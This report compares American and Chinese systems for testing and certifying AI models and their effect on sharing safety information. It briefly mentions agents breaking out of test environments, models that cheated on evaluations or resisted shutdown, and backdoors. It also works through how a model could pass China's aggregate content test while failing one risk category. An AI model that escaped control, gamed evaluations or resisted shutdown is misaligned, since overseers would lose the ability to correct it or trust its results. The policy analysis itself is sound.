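# Separate AI safety certification in the United States and China, and its effect on international information sharing

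## What a safety certificate is and what information it carries

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced AI, and each is building its own system for testing AI models and vouching for their safety. American testing centres on the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the federal standards institute NIST. US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since September 2026. China's main regulator of public AI services, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), registers generative AI services and sets security requirements for them. Both countries withhold some of what they learn for national security reasons.

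In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a mechanism for quickly alerting each other's governments to serious AI incidents. In November, Bessent said the two sides would work out how to exchange such warnings and how to share ways of testing advanced models. The mechanism was not yet in operation, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which drew on Reuters reporting. Separate certification systems may hinder these exchanges. How much they do depends on what a certificate is and how much of the knowledge behind it is shared outside the laboratory.

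Neither the United States nor China yet issues a general safety certificate for frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Many claims about the effects of AI certification are therefore inferences from narrower existing schemes or from other industries.

### A certificate for a washing machine

Electrical appliances are useful for explaining certification terms because the United States and China belong to the same system for accepting test reports on them. For example, a Chinese manufacturer may want to sell a washing machine in the United States.

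Certification starts with a standard, a published document that sets out requirements. The main international standard for household appliances is IEC 60335, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has a separate part for washing machines. A laboratory then tests the machine, following a fixed procedure to determine properties such as how much current leaks to the casing or how hot the motor gets. An assessor may then audit the factory, gathering information about it and judging it against requirements set beforehand. Finally, a certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines certification as a statement by a third party that a product has been shown to meet the requirements. The third party must be independent of the maker and have no interest in the product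 as a user. When the manufacturer makes the same statement about its own product, the term is "declaration". The whole process, from the first test to the certificate, is called conformity assessment.

A certificate deserves little trust if nobody has checked the certifier. Accreditation is that check, a formal finding that a laboratory or certification body is competent, impartial and consistent at specific tasks. CNAS, the Chinese accreditation service, has accredited the China Quality Certification Centre (CQC) as a product certifier since April 2005. CNAS's *General Product Certification Body Accredited Scopes* (2026) takes 120 pages to list what CQC may certify, including products as specific as solvent coatings for woodenware.

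So far the certificate is Chinese, so an American certifier could insist on testing the machine again. Mutual recognition is an agreement to accept the other country's test reports or certificates instead. For appliances, the agreement is the CB ("certification body") scheme, run by IECEE, a part of the IEC. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* gives the scheme's ideal as "one product, one test, one mark". Intertek, a testing company, describes the procedure. The manufacturer applies to a national certification body, whose laboratory tests the machine against the IEC standard. The body then issues a CB certificate and a test report. Certification bodies abroad review both documents and grant their own local certificates, which spares the manufacturer most of the repeat testing.

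China joined the scheme in 1990, according to *CNCA*, IECEE's membership entry for the Chinese certification authority. The United States joined in 1992, and IECEE lists both as voting members. In China, CQC issues CB certificates and converts foreign ones into its own, according to CQC's *IECEE-CB Certification*. The safety company UL is one of CQC's American counterparts.

The scheme works even though the two countries' rules differ. China has declared differences between its washing-machine standard, GB 4706.24, and the IEC text, and the US committee updated its list of departures from the general appliance standard in November 2024. IECEE takes such differences into account as long as national standards stay reasonably close to the international ones. Confidence in the results, and therefore mutual recognition, depends on member laboratories and certifiers assessing one another's competence,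 according to IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019). Some testing for US certifiers takes place in China, where IECEE lists at least four laboratories that work for them.

### What the certificate leaves out

An assessment ends in a decision that fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated", in the wording of ISO/IEC, and only a positive decision leads to a certificate. If a machine's motor overheats in two trials and the machine passes a third after a redesign, it receives the same certificate as a machine that passed the first time. The certificate identifies the product and the standard, but a bare statement of conformity doesn't show how close the result was or what went wrong during testing.

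That is enough for a shopper, but an engineer in another country working on a similar motor would learn most from the two failures and the redesign. The CB scheme partly addresses this problem by sending the test report with the certificate, so the receiving certifier can review the evidence as well as the result.

The same two layers are appearing in AI. The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI assessment schemes in October 2026, and clients who pass the risk management assessment receive a certificate, a mark to display and a separate technical assessment report, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. A foreign government that saw only the mark would learn very little beyond the fact that the client had passed BSI's assessment.

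The gap between verdict and evidence is probably wider for frontier models than for appliances. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. Auditors and companies could publish summaries or redacted reports, while company boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full text. A regulator in a rival country would presumably get only the published version. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, whereas every washing machine of a given design is supposed to match the tested sample. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings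 to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

A certificate that states only a trusted assessor's verdict can still be useful, because it can be shared across borders when the full report cannot. Much of the evidence about a frontier model is confidential for good reason, and some of it would help an attacker. But the verdict alone gives the recipient no evidence to check or learn from.

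### What exists for frontier models so far

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American scheme, which grew out of Executive Order 14409, is voluntary and covers hacking capability. A model could complete the tests without anyone checking whether it helps people make chemical weapons. Buyers may still infer more about a model's safety than the tests cover. According to *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (PYMNTS, 2026), banks and other regulated firms could come to treat the government check as a seal of inspection.

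China keeps a register of generative AI models but has no general safety certificate for them. By June 2025, developers had registered 401 models with the CAC, according to the *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) from the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). Registration covers offering a service to the public and does not establish that the underlying model is safe in general.

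Some certificates already have "AI" in their title. The best known is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers the company's procedures, and a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model. Work towards certifying AI systems themselves is at an early stage. In July 2026, ISO/IEC had only a new proposal, numbered 26741, for a standard way to describe an AI system being assessed (ISO/IEC, 2026). Within the appliance scheme, IECEE has a task force, convened by a representative of Huawei, to study both AI in products and the use of AI in assessment.

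Frontier models also have no established body of accredited assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors the companies select, and proposes a clearinghouse that would provide accreditation. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards on cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control, and that authorised auditors certify models against them, including Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Neither government has adopted MacCarthy's proposal.

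### Five kinds of safety information

A certificate carries only a small part of safety information, which here means anything that helps others prevent harm from AI. Different kinds of safety information are shared in very different ways. DualChem, an American chemistry benchmark from October 2026, contains examples of three of these kinds. It is a standardised test for AI models that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes what the work involved.

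The test consists of 600 questions on realistic chemistry tasks that could be used for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale keeps the data private because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested. A description of the method is easy to share, but another country cannot repeat the test without the questions, and each additional holder raises the risk of a leak.

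Capability results are test scores. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best. These scores are easy to send but hard to interpret without the test questions.

The safeguard weakness surprised Scale's own research lead. In Scale's own measurements, models usually answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous, and how readily they answered did not track the balance of risk and benefit. This is the most useful part of the study to a foreigner, because a developer in Shanghai could look for the same gap in its own models the next day, but it is also the most useful part to somebody looking for a model to misuse.

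Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for them on 16 October 2026. The practices focus on the "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An agent breaking out of a test environment would be an example. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to share information with CAISSI and the NSA about these incidents and about near-misses, which no certificate would mention.

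A good incident report should explain causes and can take weeks. An urgent warning may concern the same event, but it has to arrive while the recipient can still act, even if the sender understands little about what happened. The notification mechanism that Bessent and He discussed is meant for such warnings. According to VOA, its purpose is to prevent incidents or misunderstandings from growing into national security crises. The mechanism is not yet working, so officials have mostly had to contact one another directly.

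### The sharing chain

For any of these to prevent harm in the other country, six things have to happen:

1. Somebody finds the problem.
2. They record it in a form that others can use, with the model version, the procedure and the results.
3. The law permits its release.
4. Somebody sends it through a channel that reaches the right people.
5. The recipients believe it.
6. They act on it.

The DualChem weakness is a fair test case. Scale found it, and the headline finding is public. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to repeat the measurement would need the questions, which Scale withholds, and officials might also object to releasing detailed material on dangerous chemistry. Press coverage can carry the summary, but a government channel for the rest is still under discussion. The laboratory would also need a reason to trust the result. Washing machine certifiers can rely on having inspected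 one another, but American and Chinese AI testers have no comparable arrangement. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that verification could give each country more confidence that the other is keeping its safety commitments, though commitments are somewhat different from test results.

Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. They conclude that a hotline would have little to transmit until companies supply this information. At the receiving end, they note, China spreads oversight across the CAC, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the state planning commission and other agencies, and has no specialised central body like CAISSI.

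Each step depends on the one before it, so a single failure can block safety information. The split between the two systems can cause failures at one or more steps. Incompatible tests produce records that the other side cannot use. Secrecy and export rules prevent the release of information, and a missing or untested emergency line leaves no reliable way to send a warning. Excluding the other country's laboratories and experts takes away reasons for that country to believe the information it receives.

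National certification could also strengthen the chain. A scheme that required developers to run tests and record the results in a fixed format would create information that does not exist today. The later steps would then determine whether that information reached the other country.

### Three things called fragmentation

People who worry about fragmentation in AI governance may have any of three situations in mind, and these do not have to occur together.

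American and Chinese appliance standards differ in ways that both countries have documented, but test reports still pass between the two countries. Such differences cost manufacturers money, but they do little harm to the sharing of safety information as long as each country can see what the other measured.

A country can refuse to recognise foreign test results and still learn from them. Its authority may read the report but insist on its own test before it lets the product in. Aircraft regulators do this for some findings and accept others outright. Repeating a test duplicates work, but the second test sometimes catches what the first one missed.

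Countries can refuse to communicate, or forbid their companies and laboratories from doing so. Either choice directly reduces the safety information that is shared, and there may be no substitute for an urgent warning.

Governments do mix these. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains that commits them to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. VOA reported this days before a summit at which the United States and China expected to discuss AI, including warnings and test methods. MacCarthy would also start with an exchange on risks and how to assess them, without expecting any agreement at that stage. Common standards and recognised certificates would come later, if at all.

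## How the United States tests AI models and vouches for them

No single American office tests frontier models and vouches for the results. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models get the closest government attention, and the director of the NSA has the final say. CAISSI, the civilian testing centre, still examines models but has stopped publishing its assessments. Six technology companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors. Almost all of this is voluntary, and outsiders see very little of the results.

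### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, contains the testing procedure. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Suppose an American developer is training a model that looks unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

The developer first asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". Nothing in the order forces it to ask.

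Officials then measure the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build this benchmark and set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. CAISI's parent, NIST, has only a consulting role. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a developer has no right to see its own model's results.

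The NSA director decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the date when the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners". The terms of access protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The public may get the model later than those partners, though press reports often describe the process as a review before public release.

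The developer and the government choose those partners together, and give them the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could look for security flaws in its network before criminals have an equally capable model.

None of this produces a certificate. A "covered" designation means that a model has shown enough hacking ability to concern the NSA, whereas certification would mean that it had met set requirements. Section 3 also rules out licensing, since it may not be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order therefore gives officials no power to stop a release, whatever they find in the 30 days.

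The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. It also warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems would make those systems a target for attackers.

Developers have some reason to doubt that the scheme is as voluntary as it looks. In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, on national security grounds. The block lasted nearly three weeks, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had addressed the government's concerns, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Section 3 does not authorise such a block, so the government must have relied on some other authority. Adam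 Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". One episode, involving a company already in a dispute with the administration, is weak evidence for that claim, but developers would probably remember it when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

### The unpublished framework

The order left the working rules to a framework that agencies would design with developers. A White House official said on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. The official replied that unclassified material was not necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone. Companies saw the final text at a meeting in early August but could not scan or photograph it. According to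 Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they have since been working essentially from memory.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued federal agencies for the records. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government responded with 132 pages that revealed the framework only "very partly". The government does not appear to have officially published the framework by early December.

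Other public information about the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who attended the briefings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their release version. This makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

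The framework does not cover open-weight models. This is a strange gap for safety, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The framework also leaves out the best-known Chinese models as a result. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

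There is good reason to keep the benchmark questions and the threshold secret, since developers could otherwise train on the questions or aim just below the threshold. These reasons don't justify withholding the framework, which covers matters such as who may handle a model and how a company applies. Because the framework is private, US firms that missed the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about, Semafor reports. Allied governments also have to guess what it says, and even the briefed companies did not know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

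Another objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. For appliances, accreditation and mutual inspection provide that outside check. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations under existing defence contracts, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. These changes would keep the benchmark secret and still give a second group of experts a chance to find errors in it, which seems worth the extra time.

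### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under a directive from President Biden. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that the institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign allies. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing, so even then, what the public learned depended on what the parties chose to disclose.

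In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", but the centre's main job stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It would still evaluate models, write voluntary guidance and act as industry's main contact in government. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. He also told it to defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which may make other countries' regulators more cautious about its advice.

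The current name, CAISSI, reflects Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which directs agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, and the order imposes no obligations on private companies. The order also requires the president's science adviser to draft a new statutory definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, existing AI laws could apply to different systems.

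The centre has been short of money and stable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and left within a week, after the White House asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since.

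AP also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. A Wall Street Journal article from June, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had already told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409. Officials finished the framework in August, but the assessments had not resumed when AP reported in the autumn, so either the administration has found another reason for the pause or the pause has become policy.

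Since the halt, the centre has continued testing internally but no longer regularly publishes results for particular models, including Chinese ones. Some work is still made public, such as the DualChem benchmark, which Scale AI published in October under its partnership with CAISSI. The Journal's analysts thought regular publication of results was unlikely to resume if the security agencies gained more control.

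There are other signs that those agencies are gaining influence. In May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). According to the Journal, the White House then had the centre take the announcement down. The centre was also absent from Gold Eagle, a White House programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities. More recently, two former officials told AP that the administration had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, in which case the centre's tests would be better funded but foreign readers would have more reason to doubt the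 results.

Testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, poses a technical problem that money alone would not solve. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher quoted by AP, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check whether the final booking is correct, but an agent could pass that check after making a serious mistake along the way. Testers therefore need to examine every step, and no standard process for doing so exists yet.

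### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the day of the renaming order, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and describes four layers of control within each company.

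The first layer is internal controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and any attempt by a model to gain unintended access to computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor then makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they uncover.

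Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place, according to the White House statement reported by Reuters. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

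Under the Accord's timetable, the auditor is appointed a month before the deadline for minimum standards, whereas appliance testing starts from a standard. The auditor can use that month to learn how the company works, and may even improve the draft, but it has no agreed criteria to audit against until the standards exist. Because the standards are internal, two companies could pass an audit by meeting quite different requirements. Unless the signatories agree on common standards, the results will be hard to compare even within the United States.

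Auditor independence is another weak point. The company chooses and pays its auditor, and no body accredits the auditor. AP notes that AI developers can drop outside evaluators or limit their access. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its audit or send it to the government.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). General law may also give it legal force. Arnold & Porter says a signatory that broke its promises could face claims of unfair or deceptive practices, and a listed company could face a securities case if its public commitments misled investors. Customers could write the same controls into their contracts, and courts might come to regard them as reasonable care. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business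 practices, is already investigating several leading AI companies. A voluntary audit could gradually become hard to avoid, although that would take years and depend on somebody suing.

The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, now coordinates federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that appointments like Clayton's present model safety as a national security matter to be handled through executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

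### State audits and a mandatory federal review

Some states have tried to establish outside scrutiny of AI by law. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have its attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. This is closer to product certification than anything in the federal schemes. Another California measure, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, while New York's RAISE Act focuses more on developers' published safety plans and on reporting incidents to the state.

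These measures could produce written findings that federal secrecy does not cover. They could also subject developers to several auditing regimes within the United States, and the federal government may override some of them. A bipartisan draft bill would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law.

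On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make federal review of covered AI models mandatory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to these models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review would be considerably broader than the cyber benchmark in Executive Order 14409.

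The review would take up to 30 days, and could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could deploy without doing so if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a dangerous model could be deployed because an understaffed agency was too slow. The bill requires a new review after a substantial modification, which partly addresses the problem of outdated findings.

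Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The clearances matter if the most dangerous tests depend on classified knowledge. But an NSA review would keep more findings inside the security agencies. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would instead put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune (2026). A civilian agency would probably find it easier to publish results. The American AI Security Act has gone to two House committees. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

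As of early December 2026, the main American schemes and proposals compare as follows.

| Scheme | Who tests | What they test | Binding? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Cyber capabilities of closed models | No | The government; developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| CAISSI's agreements with developers | CAISSI | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks | No | Government agencies; public assessments stopped in June 2026 |
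| White House Accord | An internal team and an external auditor hired by the company | The company's controls on its models | No | A committee of the company's board |
| State audit measures | Private auditors or certifiers | Models or developers' safety practices | Varies | Varies |
| American AI Security Act (proposed) | The NSA | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Yes, if enacted | The NSA; the developer receives its recommendations |

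## How China registers, tests and approves AI services

Since 2023 China has required companies to register public chatbots. The main testing standard is published and specifies how many questions a chatbot must be tested on, whereas the American cyber benchmark is classified. Most of the Chinese test questions concern offensive or illegal content. Rules on hacking, weapons and loss of human control came later, and most are still guidance or drafts.

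### One chatbot from filing to supervision

For a start-up in Chengdu that wants to offer its own model to the public as a chatbot, the most important rules are the CAC's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 17 of the Measures applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This covers practically any chatbot open to everyone, but not a model that the company uses only in-house, however capable the model is.

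The start-up files its algorithm in a register kept by the CAC. The register is older than the chatbot rules and first covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app. Companies have made more than 6,000 algorithm filings under the various regimes, according to China Briefing (2026).

The generative AI filing is separate and takes more work because it must include a safety assessment. The start-up can do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. These firms reportedly charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per filing, which would not pay for a long search for hidden dangers in a model.

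The application goes to the CAC's provincial office and then to the national one. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system that combines the company's own assessment, third-party verification, and re-checks and spot checks by the regulator. He was explaining a new government-backed framework, so parts of the system may not be in place yet.

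If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the chatbot to a public list. China Briefing reports that the list had more than 700 models by the end of 2025 and that the CAC added 48 more services in March 2026. The list identifies each service and its provider but does not include test scores.

Once a chatbot launches, the company is expected to reassess it after each important update, keep staff to monitor its output, and handle public complaints. It also has to label AI-generated content under the standard GB 45438-2025, with a visible label for users and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The CAC's draft rules for companion chatbots would require a new security assessment when a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026). Samm Sacks of the think tank New America found on a visit that by the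 summer of 2026 some companies were worried enough about the companion rules to pull their AI agents from app stores (*ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*).

Only part of this process is legally binding. The Interim Measures require the company to register and carry out a safety assessment, and the labelling standard is also compulsory, as its "GB" prefix indicates. But the sample sizes and pass marks come from GB/T 45654-2025, where "/T" marks a recommended standard. China Briefing notes that regulators frequently use such standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding rules, so a start-up that ignored this one would be taking a considerable risk. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing regime. That seems fair because, although the process is formally a filing, the company has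 to pass the assessment before it can open the service.

### Inside GB/T 45654-2025

The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published the standard as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated it into English. Its drafters included CESI, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. The companies therefore helped write the tests for their own services. This probably made the tests more practical, but it also gave the companies a chance to keep the pass marks at a level they could meet.

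The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
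| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the state or the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism. They are in the same group as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which most American companies also try to keep out of their chatbots. "False and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws" could be political or not, depending on how officials interpret them. No item explicitly covers helping someone build a weapon or write malware, or a model escaping human control.

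The standard also covers technical safety, though nearly all of its measured tests are about content. Companies have to audit their software for vulnerabilities and look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They also have to monitor user input for attacks on the model and keep the systems that train it separate from those that run it. An assessor checks most of this by reviewing documents. For backdoors, the assessor reviews the company's technical plans and confirms that it has records of looking for them and dealing with any it found. The standard doesn't require the company to detect a set of planted backdoors or meet a pass rate.

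The standard's requirements begin with the training data. Before collecting from a website or a supplier, the company takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means containing one of the first 29 risks, the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection, with the same 5% limit, and then filters everything before training. A company that uses foreign data, which here includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, has to combine it "reasonably" with data from mainland China, but the standard gives no ratio.

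An assessor then tests both the data and the finished model.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
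| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test prevents developers from making a chatbot safe simply by having it decline anything that sounds political. The questions the chatbot has to answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health. Together with the content test, this pushes developers towards a chatbot that discusses Chinese politics in acceptable terms instead of avoiding the subject.

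At the 90% pass mark, a model can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. Because the standard has no separate pass mark for each risk, a model could pass even if it answered every question about one risk badly. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 badly would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test might not detect the problem either. With the minimum of 20 terrorism questions in a bank of 500, a sample of 300 would contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96%. A regulator who saw the individual answers would surely object, but the overall scores would not reveal the problem.

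Companies also write their own questions and are supposed to update them every month, so 93% at one company may come from a harder test than 95% at another. The refusal marks come from an appendix of reference methods, while the 90% mark is in the main text. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions whether anyone can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

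### Adding severe risks

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has been expanding the official list of AI risks. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and those to society. The risks include AI assistance with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as misuse of open-source models. The framework is guidance, so companies are not required to follow it.

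Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is already showing signs of improving itself, and asks whether its development could outpace people's ability to foresee and control it. A long appendix covers AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* notes that the new version discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or resisted orders to shut down. The framework also lists supply chain disruption caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI, which few American safety researchers would do.

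Listing more dangers doesn't provide a way to test for them. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media at the launch that China urgently needed regular, specialised testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. GB/T 45654, which covers at least the first two, had already been in force for ten months. His remarks support the suspicion that the paper-based checks are finding few problems.

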